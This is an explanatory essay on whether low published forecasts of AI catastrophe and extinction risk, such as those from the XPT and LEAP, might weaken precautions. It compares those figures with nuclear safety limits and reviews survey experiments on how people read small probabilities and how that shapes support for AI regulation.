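# Complacency and Risk Compensation from Reassuring AI Risk Forecasts

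## Reassuring AI forecasts and how they could weaken precautions

Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe differ widely. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%. Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accurate probability forecasts on short-term questions. For an AI catastrophe by 2100, which the organisers defined as an event in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years, the two groups' medians were 2.13% and 12%. These figures come from a summary by Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which ran the tournament.

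The low figures matter even apart from their accuracy, because governments and AI companies may act on them. A *reassuring forecast* is a published estimate or assurance, in numbers or words, that a serious AI harm is unlikely. A *precaution* is any step that takes money or time and lowers the chance or size of harm, such as testing, safeguards, delay or regulation. A low estimate therefore gives people a reason to take fewer precautions, and often a good one. A family that moves uphill, for example, can sensibly drop its flood insurance. *Complacency* means relaxing precautions further than the evidence behind the estimate justifies. The dispute is over whether reassuring AI forecasts lead to complacency or only to sensible savings.

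### How the XPT produced its numbers

The psychologist Philip Tetlock co-founded FRI to study and improve forecasting methods. Its tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. According to the tournament's report, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts, of whom 32 specialised in AI and the rest in nuclear weapons, biology, climate or long-run risks in general. Superforecasters usually earn that label by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a geopolitical tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored, as Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues explain in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The questions in such tournaments concern elections, prices or protests a year or two ahead.

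Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, described the procedure in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Each person first made forecasts alone. The organisers then put superforecasters and experts in separate teams and asked everyone to revise their forecasts. Next they merged the teams, so that the two groups had to argue with each other. Finally, each team looked at other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. At every stage, people wrote down the reasons for their forecasts.

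Forecasting contests normally reward accuracy, but no one would be alive to be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction by 2100. For dates after 2030, FRI therefore used reciprocal scoring, in which participants predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would forecast, and those who came closest scored best. The high scorers tended to give lower risks. The median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 3% among all AI experts and 0.24% among the top-scoring fifth. This is weak evidence for the low estimates, because that top fifth consisted of only five people. The superforecasters outscored the experts only because they were better at predicting one another, and Hadshar notes that they are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

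Months of argument changed few minds, even though FRI offered money for persuading others. The peer-reviewed account, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), suggests that participants sought evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely because they would get no embarrassing feedback on forecasts about the distant future. It also reports that the strongest proponents of AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were. The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement treat AI as a leading threat.

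None of this shows that the superforecasters were right. The Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well on 38 short-run questions that resolved by mid-2025, and that both underestimated AI progress. Karger told his interviewers that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains", and one result supports this. When FRI asked members of the public to estimate extinction risk in odds instead of percentages, their estimates were about a million times lower. An FRI employee, commenting under the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, guessed that the wording had affected the tournament's own participants less.

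### What a newer panel expects

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) began a repeated survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *Introducing LEAP* describes a panel of 339 experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult (76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 AI policy specialists), along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, used the XPT's definition of a catastrophe but asked for the risk under different assumptions about AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario AI is merely a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The table compares the medians from FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* with those of the XPT.

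| Median estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe: XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe: XPT AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI catastrophe: LEAP experts, slow progress, 2026 | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| AI catastrophe: LEAP experts, rapid progress, 2026 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AI extinction: XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
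| AI extinction: XPT AI experts, 2022 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

For 2100, the LEAP experts' figure under slow progress is close to the XPT superforecasters' figure, and their figure under rapid progress is close to that of the XPT's AI experts. Different people gave these answers almost four years apart, so the match may be partly luck. But a similar shift appeared within the XPT. The superforecasters who answered a follow-up survey had put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%. When FRI asked them to assume that artificial general intelligence (roughly, cheap AI that can fully replace human labour) arrives by 2070, they said 1%. Anyone who quotes the LEAP panel's 2% without its condition therefore assumes a particular pace of AI progress. The panel was split on that pace. In 2025 the average expert expected 28% of panellists to say, in 2030, that the world most resembled a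 slow scenario, and 23% a rapid one.

The size of the harm being forecast matters just as much. In the same ninth wave, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts, defined "catastrophic" as more than a million deaths or $100 billion. On current trends, the experts saw at least a 10% chance of such an outcome within five years in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk. Someone could quote either survey to alarm an audience, or use the XPT's definition to calm one.

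Some of the remaining disagreement is about timing. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later FRI exercise with 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, most of them superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. But when FRI asked about the next 1,000 years and a somewhat broader set of bad outcomes, the sceptics gave 30% and the concerned group 40%. A government that reads 0.12% as "AI is safe" has misunderstood the sceptics, who mostly think the danger is further off.

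### Panels, developers and officials

A panel's probability estimate is only one form of reassurance. It specifies an event and a date, and it usually comes from people with nothing to sell, but no one can check its accuracy in time for the check to be useful.

AI developers also reassure the public by testing their own models and reporting that the risk is acceptable. Some of these assurances rest on uplift studies, which measure how much an AI system increases a person's ability to do harm, compared with other available tools. Such an assurance concerns one model in its current form, so it bears directly on the decision to release that model, and outsiders with enough access can repeat the tests. However, the developer makes money from the release.

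Officials tend to describe risks in words rather than numbers. They call a risk "low" or say that it is not likely soon, as a House of Lords committee did about AI catastrophe in 2024. Such a judgement carries the authority of the state and can steer budgets, but it has no fixed meaning. Luisa Rodriguez, interviewing Karger, wondered whether people who call AI risk "high" mean 2%, which is high given the consequences, or 40%, or even 80%. "Low" is just as unclear, because an official may mean that the risk is low this year, low for the average citizen, or low so long as present measures stay in place, and a listener can easily confuse these meanings.

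### From a low number to a higher risk

The worry about these assurances is that someone publishes a low risk estimate, decision-makers believe it and cut precautions, and the real risk then rises. Any of these steps might not happen.

Decision-makers may ignore or distrust the estimate. Karger cited research by Michael Horowitz and co-authors on the US intelligence agencies, which experimented with crowd forecasts and found them accurate but left them out of their internal reporting. Analysts had little to gain from taking part, and senior people wanted explanations and "weren't really ready to just take a number and run". A minister who dislikes one estimate can also pick another, since median estimates of the probability of the same catastrophe by 2100 range from 2% to 12%.

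Believing a reassuring forecast need not make people less cautious either. For example, when FRI asked the XPT's superforecasters how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the various threats to humanity, they gave the largest share to AI. But when they had to divide $50 billion in a world with no existing spending, they put nuclear weapons first and AI second in the closing survey. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded at the margin, which is consistent with thinking the risk small. The LEAP experts gave even odds that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

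Precautions can also weaken for reasons unrelated to forecasts, such as cost, competition or a change of government. Politicians who have already decided to deregulate may quote a low estimate afterwards. A speech that quotes an estimate therefore shows only that decision-makers cited it. To show that the estimate caused their decision, one needs some reason to think they would have chosen differently without it. Even if the estimate did cause the decision, the decision may still have been right.

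Cutting precautions raises the risk only if the precautions worked. Dropping a test that could not have detected the danger changes little. Where the precautions did work, risk compensation and moral hazard can add to the damage. *Risk compensation* is taking more risk because one feels safer, as when a driver with better brakes drives faster. An AI company reassured by the forecasts might release models sooner as well as test them less. *Moral hazard* is taking too little care because others bear part of the loss, and it requires no false belief. A developer could read every forecast correctly and still spend too little on safety because most of the victims of an accident would be strangers. So if a company weakens its safeguards after a reassuring forecast, the forecast did not necessarily make it complacent.

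### Whether forecasts reach decision-makers

There is at least testimony that people in power see these forecasts. In *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, a former top-ranked player on the prediction site Manifold argued that forecasting had not proved very useful. If that means decision-makers don't use forecasts, reassuring ones can't weaken precautions. FRI's chief executive replied in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop* that the institute had informed decisions on AI companies' capability scaling policies, which set out the safeguards a company will apply as its models grow more powerful. The reply added that FRI had advised senior US national security decision-makers and was in contact with the Congressional Budget Office, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the British science ministry.

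Outsiders can check very little of this, because the chief executive says FRI cannot share the details. The chief executive also declares an interest in the matter. The one public case is evidence against complacency. XPT participants predicted that AI systems would soon reach top scores on most existing benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability. According to the chief executive, this forecast helped prompt Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, to invite proposals for better benchmarks, which led to more spending on measuring AI.

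A reader of the reply argued that advice from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had "plausibly made the scaling policies worse", because superforecasters give low odds of extinction. The chief executive answered that the work with companies had mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and experts largely agree. This answer is fair but incomplete. In a memo on its biological risk study, FRI reported that the median expert put the baseline risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3% a year, and raised it to 1.5% if language models gained certain capabilities. A company that took those numbers seriously would have reason to add safeguards. But nobody can tell which numbers the companies weighed without seeing the private advice, as the reader admitted.

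Open reliance on the lower estimates is easier to find among researchers. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, Clancy (2023) had to choose between the two groups to weigh the benefits of science against its dangers, and judged the superforecasters more likely to be right about catastrophic risk. Clancy reasoned that the participants who best predicted others' views gave lower risk estimates, that the most worried participants showed signs of a pessimistic bias, and that the limited evidence on track records tended to favour generalists. Because this reasoning is public, a critic who distrusts reciprocal scoring can see how much of it to discount. The companies and agencies that FRI has advised have given the public no such account.

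## Whether a one-percent chance of human extinction is reassuring

Whether a low estimate of AI risk should reassure a government depends on what the government compares it with. A 1% chance of rain is no reason to carry an umbrella, but no airline could sell tickets for a flight with a 1% chance of crashing. A 1% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 is a useful test case because it lies between the XPT superforecasters' median of 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%.

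The simplest way to account for the size of the loss is to multiply it by its probability. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so a 1% chance that all of them die amounts to 82 million expected deaths, and a 0.38% chance to about 31 million. These are averages over possible futures. At 1%, everybody dies in one future out of 100, and there is no extinction in the rest. Spread over the 74 years to 2100, 82 million deaths come to 1.1 million a year, close to the 1.2 million people who the World Health Organization estimates die on the roads each year. Governments spend a lot on road safety without letting it override everything else, so the comparison can be used to argue that a 1% chance is reassuring or that it isn't.

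Regulators usually set limits per year. If the danger is the same in every year, 1% over 74 years is about 1 in 7,400 a year, and the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 1 in 19,500. But their medians imply a risk of about 1 in 80,000 a year until 2050 and 1 in 14,000 a year after that, which puts more than nine-tenths of the total after 2050. An official could therefore quote today's yearly figure accurately and leave out most of the danger.

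### What nuclear regulators allow

Nuclear regulators have quantified the risk of rare disasters for decades. A common measure is core damage frequency, the yearly chance that an accident damages a reactor's core. *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026) compares the criteria of about twenty countries. Many use 1 in 10,000 per reactor for existing plants and 1 in 100,000 for new ones, while the Dutch regulator requires 1 in a million for both. The regulators of Belgium, Germany, Spain and Sweden set no number.

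Core damage can occur without hurting anyone outside the plant, so some regulators also set targets for the risk to the public. According to *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024), by Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), a person off the site should face at most a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of dying from an accident there, and the objective is 1 in a million. If the risk is above the upper level, ONR considers shutting the plant down. If it is below the objective, inspectors generally stop pressing for improvements, although the operator still has a legal duty to make reasonable ones. Risks between the two levels are "tolerable", which ONR distinguishes from acceptable. The operator must keep reducing them until the next measure would cost grossly more than its benefit is worth, and for high risks ONR's starting point is a cost of ten times the benefit.

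Travers (2000), in *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, quotes the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) 1986 objective that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of prompt death from all other accidents. Gordon and colleagues say this limit is usually translated as 1 in 2 million a year.

The table spreads the extinction risk evenly over the years to 2100, then divides the yearly risk by each of these figures. A result above 1 means the yearly risk exceeds the limit or target.

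| Limit or target | Yearly probability | 1% by 2100 | 0.38% by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core damage, many existing reactors | 1 in 10,000 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Core damage, many new reactors | 1 in 100,000 | 14 | 5 |
| Death of a person off site, British upper level | 1 in 10,000 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Death of a person off site, British objective | 1 in a million | 135 | 51 |
| Prompt death of a neighbour, US objective | 1 in 2 million | 270 | 103 |
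| 100 or more deaths, British upper level | 1 in 100,000 | 14 | 5 |
| 100 or more deaths, British objective | 1 in 10 million | 1,350 | 510 |

A 1% risk exceeds every figure in the table. The superforecasters' 0.38% is below two of them, so a minister could truthfully say it falls within the range Britain tolerates for people living beside a reactor. But that comparison measures only one person's chance of dying and leaves out that everyone would die together. Even in the rows on mass accidents, extinction counts as no worse than an accident that kills a hundred people.

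Some regulators tighten their limits as the possible death toll grows. Under the Dutch rule, an accident that kills *n* people, where *n* is more than ten, may have a yearly probability of at most 0.001/*n*². Ten times as many deaths must be a hundred times less likely, so the limit is 1 in 10 million a year for 100 deaths and 1 in a billion for 1,000. Extended to 8.2 billion deaths, the formula gives about 1.5 × 10⁻²³ a year. A 1% risk of extinction by 2100 works out to roughly nine quintillion times that yearly limit. The Dutch did not write the rule for extinction risks, and nobody could prove that any new technology meets a limit that low.

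### Why extinction does not fit these scales

Reactor limits assume that some accidents will happen and that society will survive them. If each of the world's little over 400 reactors had a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of core damage, one would suffer it about every 25 years. Regulators can accept this partly because they learn from each accident. Travers recounts that the American safety goals grew out of the inquiry into the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. After human extinction, nobody would be left to hold an inquiry, compensate the victims or tighten the rules.

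The estimates are also of different kinds. Engineers calculate core damage frequency from how pumps, valves and operators might fail and how those failures could combine, and they have records of many such failures. Nobody has comparable records for AI extinction, so forecasters rely mostly on judgement. Even in the nuclear field, ONR warns that experience of the worst accidents is limited and uncertainty about them is greater. It does not apply its numerical framework to sabotage or terrorism, because such estimates cannot capture how an intelligent adversary plans around defences. Many accounts of AI extinction involve such an adversary, either a person who misuses an AI system or a system that pursues its own aims.

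Nuclear regulators don't rely on a single number either. When the NRC drafted a new licensing rule for advanced reactors, a commenter asked it to set a figure for acceptable risk. NRC (2026) replied that its old health objectives were one acceptable approach, that applicants could propose others, and that no single requirement determined whether a plant was "safe enough". Campaigners have their own reasons to distrust such figures. At a 1999 workshop, a representative of the consumer group Public Citizen worried that the NRC would use revised safety goals to relax its regulations, and doubted the risk calculations behind those goals.

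### The case that 1% is intolerable

The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent asked how improbable extinction would have to be before scientists could reasonably risk it. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) examined the safety reviews of a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. Some people feared that its collisions might create "killer strangelets", hypothetical particles that would convert ordinary matter into more strangelets until they had consumed the Earth. Two groups of physicists argued that the risk had to be small because natural collisions of the same type had been happening for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars. One group calculated that the chance of a rapid catastrophe over the collider's ten-year life was below 2 in 100 million, and called this safe. Kent multiplied that bound by the six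 billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. He argued that no government would have approved the experiment if it had been certain to kill 120 people.

The other group's first report described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent criticised this, the group removed the reassuring language and declined to say what level of risk was acceptable. Kent understood, however, that the US government had authorised the collider partly on the basis of the first version, and in April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to it. If he was right, officials relied on a reassurance that the group later withdrew. The decision could still have been sound, because the physicists also had strong theoretical reasons to think the disaster impossible. Their calculations gave only an upper limit on the risk, and Kent accepted that the risk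 might well be zero.

Kent then worked out stricter standards. For a risk to be negligible, the expected deaths should be well below one, which for six billion people means a probability far below 1.6 in 10 billion. British policy on radioactive waste was stricter, allowing at most a one-in-a-million yearly risk of killing about five people. Scaled up to six billion deaths, that gives about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. Kent also counted future people. If ten billion people are alive at any time, each living a century, for the billion years the Earth may have left, extinction now would prevent 10¹⁷ lives, and the limit falls to 10⁻²² a year. Even without counting future people, a 1% risk by 2100 is more than a hundred billion times the standard based on radioactive waste.

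Few people have named the highest risk of catastrophe they would accept in a real decision. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, reportedly said that the first tests would not have gone ahead if the chance of a global catastrophe had been above three in a million. Kent found no calculation that could have produced this figure, and Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem at Los Alamos, thought Compton had made it up. The figure is still useful as a statement of the risk Compton would accept during a world war, and 1% is more than 3,000 times higher.

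In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He supposed that most people see the bigger difference between peace and the 99% war. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because survivors could rebuild and civilisation might continue for a very long time. Toby Ord developed the idea in *The Precipice* (2020), stressing that no later generation could correct the mistake. For someone who accepts this argument, 82 million expected deaths are only a small part of the expected loss from a 1% risk of extinction, because the loss also includes the future people who would never live.

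Kent did not know whether most people would agree. In 2019 the psychologists Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested Parfit's comparison on members of the public. As Parfit had guessed, most saw a bigger difference between peace and near-extinction than between near-extinction and extinction. More of them agreed with Parfit that the second difference is bigger when the researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences. A democratic government therefore can't assume that its voters give future generations as much weight as Ord does.

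Some AI researchers reject a 1% risk without any such calculation. Fortune (2025) quotes Yoshua Bengio, an AI pioneer who founded a nonprofit to build safer systems, as saying that human extinction and the destruction of democracies are each so bad that even a 1% chance is "not acceptable". This is incomplete as a rule for governments, because it doesn't specify what risk would be low enough or account for what society might gain by taking it.

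### The case against letting 1% decide policy

AI's potential benefits are also the obvious objection to Kent's standards. The knowledge a collider offers can wait, but AI may help to cure diseases, so people could also die because of a delay. Kent called the objection partly fair, but pointed out that benefits can justify a risk but can't make it negligible. A government that accepts a 1% risk for AI's benefits should say so and defend that choice, instead of telling the public that the risk is too small to matter.

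A harder problem is that large enough stakes outweigh every other consideration. If extinction would prevent 10¹⁷ future lives, a project that lowered its probability by one in a billion would save 100 million lives in expectation and outrank almost any health programme. Anyone could claim an effect that small without risk of being refuted. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger gets money from someone by promising a reward so large that even a tiny chance of it seems worth paying for.

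Defenders of precaution answer that 1% is far larger than one in a billion. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, drew starting estimates from past events, such as the extinctions that followed the spread of humans and earlier inventions that seemed threatening. Combining these estimates in different ways gave a chance of AI-caused extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. Freitas-Groff called the exercise rough but concluded that worry about AI is not a case of Pascal's mugging. The estimates are fragile. For species driven extinct by a more intelligent newcomer, the average is 6.7% or 0.5%, depending on the averaging formula. The figure for inventions depends heavily on an initial assumption, because no invention has yet wiped out humanity.

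The case for reducing the risk is stronger if it leaves future people out. A measure that cut the risk by a hundredth, from 1% to 0.99%, would save an expected 820,000 of the people alive today. Valuing each life at $1 million, a fraction of the figure US agencies use, makes that cut worth $820 billion. The argument is weakest on the size of the cut, because nobody knows whether a given test or delay would lower the risk by a tenth, a hundredth or nothing. Even for a large risk, it makes little sense to spend money that cannot reduce it.

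Other dangers also compete for the same money and attention. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the XPT superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 9%. They gave AI about 2%, so they thought most of the danger came from other causes. Some people involved in collider policy argued more broadly that a new risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid, which Kent put at between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion a year. Kent thought this irrational. An industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year could not defend itself by saying that everyone dies eventually. A 1% risk from AI would also fail the asteroid test by a factor of more than 10,000.

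The philosopher David Thorstad argues in a series of essays, *Exaggerating the Risks*, that prominent estimates of existential risk, including Ord's, have much less evidence behind them than their influence suggests. Karger recalled that when an expert in the XPT cited Ord's book as the basis for a forecast, a superforecaster objected that this was just one philosopher's opinion. If the true risk were 0.01% rather than 1%, it would still mean 820,000 expected deaths and a yearly risk of 1 in 740,000, slightly above the level at which British inspectors generally stop pressing a nuclear operator for further safety improvements. A correction of that size would make many expensive precautions hard to justify, but the risk would not be negligible.

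Thorstad's *High Risk, Low Reward* disputes the claim that preventing extinction has astronomical value. Suppose the risk of extinction is 1% in this century and in every later one. Humanity can then expect to last about 100 centuries, so removing this century's risk gains 1% of 100 centuries, or one century of human life. With a 10% risk in every century the gain is the same, because humanity could expect only ten centuries. The stakes are as large as Ord's only if the risk falls to almost nothing once humanity has survived the present period, which Ord thinks is possible. But someone who expects dangerous inventions to keep coming cannot also count on a billion years of future people. Even so, a century of human life amounts to billions of lives, so Thorstad's argument undermines the case for almost unlimited spending but not the ordinary case for precaution.

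### How people read small probabilities

Few people do this arithmetic when they hear a forecast. In the 1979 paper that introduced prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky observed that people either ignore very unlikely events or give them too much weight. Gary McClelland, William Schulze and Don Coursey saw both reactions in a 1993 experiment on insurance. Some participants would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a loss, while others offered far more than they could expect to lose on average. Someone who rounds 1% down to zero will relax too much even if the forecast is accurate.

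Strong emotion can have the opposite effect. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term *probability neglect* for the tendency to focus on a frightening outcome and disregard its likelihood. In 2001 Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid an electric shock. The typical answer was $7 for a 1% chance of the shock and $10 for a 99% chance. For the same chances of losing $20, the typical answers were $1 and $18. If people react to extinction as they did to the shock, those who picture it vividly may worry almost as much at 0.38% as at 3%, while those who find it abstract may dismiss both numbers. A lower forecast would not much change how worried either group is.

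People also react differently to the same probability depending on how it is written. Paul Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor (2000) asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists whether they would discharge a psychiatric patient. Of the clinicians told that similar patients had a 20% chance of committing a violent act, 21% refused. Of those told that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit one, 41% refused, probably because "20 out of 100" makes people picture actual violent patients more than "20%" does. A government that wants to calm the public about AI would therefore do better to describe the risk of extinction as "1%" than as "1 in 100".

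The period a forecast covers makes a similar difference. In a 1978 study, Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein told some people the tiny risk of dying in a car on a single trip, and told others the risk over a lifetime of driving, which was about 1%. Although both figures described the same danger, 39% of those given the lifetime figure expected to wear seat belts more often, compared with 10% of those given the single-trip figure. By the same logic, "1 in 7,400 a year" is likely to sound safer than "1% by 2100".

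Many people also find it hard to judge how small a probability is. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris about an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was optimistic about AI and put the chance that it would cause human extinction at perhaps 15%. The same difficulty may explain why the public's estimates fell steeply when the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) showed people a list of eight or ten unlikely events with known probabilities. Their median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 went from 2% to 1 in 30 million, or from 164 million expected deaths to about 270. The list may have given them a better sense of scale, or it may have suggested smaller numbers. When FRI removed the least likely events from the list, several respondents chose the lowest number that remained. Karger was unsure whether they had misjudged the odds or only meant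 that extinction was very unlikely.

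## Experiments on stated AI risks and support for regulation

People often misjudge small probabilities, but misjudging a forecast weakens precautions only if it changes what they want governments and companies to do. Researchers have tested this by giving people information about AI risk and then asking how worried they are or whether they support regulation. Most wanted to learn how to raise concern, so they tested warnings, and their results are only indirect evidence of what a reassuring forecast would do.

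### Warnings that are lower than people's own estimates

AI Impacts, a group known for surveying AI researchers, polled about 570 Americans in four rounds, the largest with 500 people. It describes the method in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Respondents first estimated the chance that very advanced AI would make humanity go extinct or leave it "substantially disempowered". Each then read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was and gave a second estimate.

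The first estimates were high, with a median of 11% and a mean of 24%. In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimate after reading an argument, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising estimates. It cited experts as giving human extinction "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)". Campaigners often cite expert opinion to show that the danger is serious, but someone who has just guessed 11% learns from this argument that experts are less worried. A commenter on the post proposed this explanation, and suspected that people first state a higher probability than they really believe, then shift it towards the experts' number.

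The effect would depend on each person's initial estimate. An earlier US survey by Rethink Priorities found a median estimate of about 15% for extinction from AI by 2100, although the most common answer was about 1%. Suppose people trust a published figure as much as their own guess, so they move halfway towards it. The table shows what their estimates would be after hearing the XPT superforecasters' 0.38%, the XPT AI experts' 3% or the 5% in the AI Impacts argument.

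| First estimate | After hearing 0.38% | After hearing 3% | After hearing 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% | 2% | 3% |
| 11% | 5.7% | 7% | 8% |
| 15% | 7.7% | 9% | 10% |
| 24% | 12.2% | 13.5% | 14.5% |

Only the person who starts at 1% would become more worried, and only after hearing 3% or 5%. On these assumptions, even the AI experts' median would reassure a typical member of the public. That would not necessarily be complacency, because someone who guessed 11% for no particular reason is right to move towards the view of people who have studied the question.

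It is also unclear whether people believe their first answers. The same reader thought the world would look quite different if the typical person really expected a one-in-nine chance of extinction. After seeing the Forecasting Research Institute's list of unlikely events, the typical person gave an estimate far below the superforecasters' 0.38%. The superforecasters' estimate could therefore calm people who had answered without the list and alarm people who had seen it.

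The poll is weak evidence. If the pollsters divided the 500 people evenly, only about 45 read each argument, and AI Impacts did no careful analysis or error checking. People found a control argument, which claimed only that AI might contribute substantially to music production, the third most compelling of the eleven, and it did better at raising estimates than two of the real arguments. One participant rated an argument four out of five for compellingness but lowered their estimate from 26% to zero. Much of the change in estimates may therefore have been noise.

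People who answered by choosing from buttons gave much lower first estimates than those who used a slider or typed a number, perhaps because buttons marked "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. Slider users changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to select the same point twice.

The first round comes closer to a test of reassurance because the pollsters listed counterarguments under each argument. In that round, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not move. When the pollsters removed the counterarguments in later rounds, more people raised their estimates than lowered them. This suggests that counterarguments can outweigh the warning they accompany, although 40 people are too few to settle it. The poll did not ask about regulation, so it can't show whether anyone who became less worried also wanted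 fewer rules.

Expert opinion may affect people differently when it comes without a probability. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which telling people about a scientific consensus increased their support for beneficial uses of AI. People may respond differently to experts who want to restrict AI.

### Forecasts that put the danger near or far

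A forecast can also reassure people by putting the danger decades away. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested the effect of a forecast's date in an experiment with 2,440 US adults, summarised in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). They randomly assigned people to a control group or to one of three groups that read a forecast of job losses from "transformative AI". Each of the three groups saw a different year, either 2026, 2030 or 2060.

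UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes the texts and questions in more detail. In each text, experts predicted that machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. Participants then estimated when their own and other people's jobs would be automated, rated their worry about losing work, and indicated their support for policies such as limits on automation.

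Only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss. If distance reassured people, its readers should have been the least worried. Menon and Zhang, who ran the survey in March 2024, suggest that people found this forecast more credible than a claim that disruption was less than three years away. Taken together, the three forecasts made people more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group was, but did not change support for a universal basic income, job retraining or limits on automation.

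This is the best evidence that stated forecasts have little effect on policy preferences, but each group had only about 600 people, so the study could easily have missed a change of less than about eight percentage points in support for a policy. Job loss is also a familiar problem, and many people already have a preferred remedy for it. Few voters have thought about how long a company should test an AI model before releasing it, so a forecast might influence them more on that question.

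### Extinction warnings and concern about present harms

A low forecast of extinction would matter less if people wanted regulation for other reasons. Critics have long argued that extinction warnings distract the public from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. One group read five news headlines about AI catastrophes, another read about present harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines.

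The catastrophe headlines slightly raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the rise was 0.31 points and was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses.

They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed significance after the correction. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment. People in every group thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause present harms than catastrophes.

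People therefore do not seem to have a fixed amount of worry that they divide among the dangers of AI. A forecast that extinction is unlikely might not change their concern about jobs and misinformation, or the support for regulation based on that concern. Hoes and Gilardi did not test this directly. Their second experiment included questions about AI policy, but the published analysis focuses on how people rated the risks.

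Survey answers also suggest that people can be optimistic about AI and still support regulating it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 US citizens in February and March 2026. According to ScienceBlog's *Most Americans think AI will make their lives worse*, 43% of those who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country still thought the government had done too little to regulate it. But these people had formed their own views, so the survey can't show how support for regulation would change if a forecast made a worried person more optimistic.

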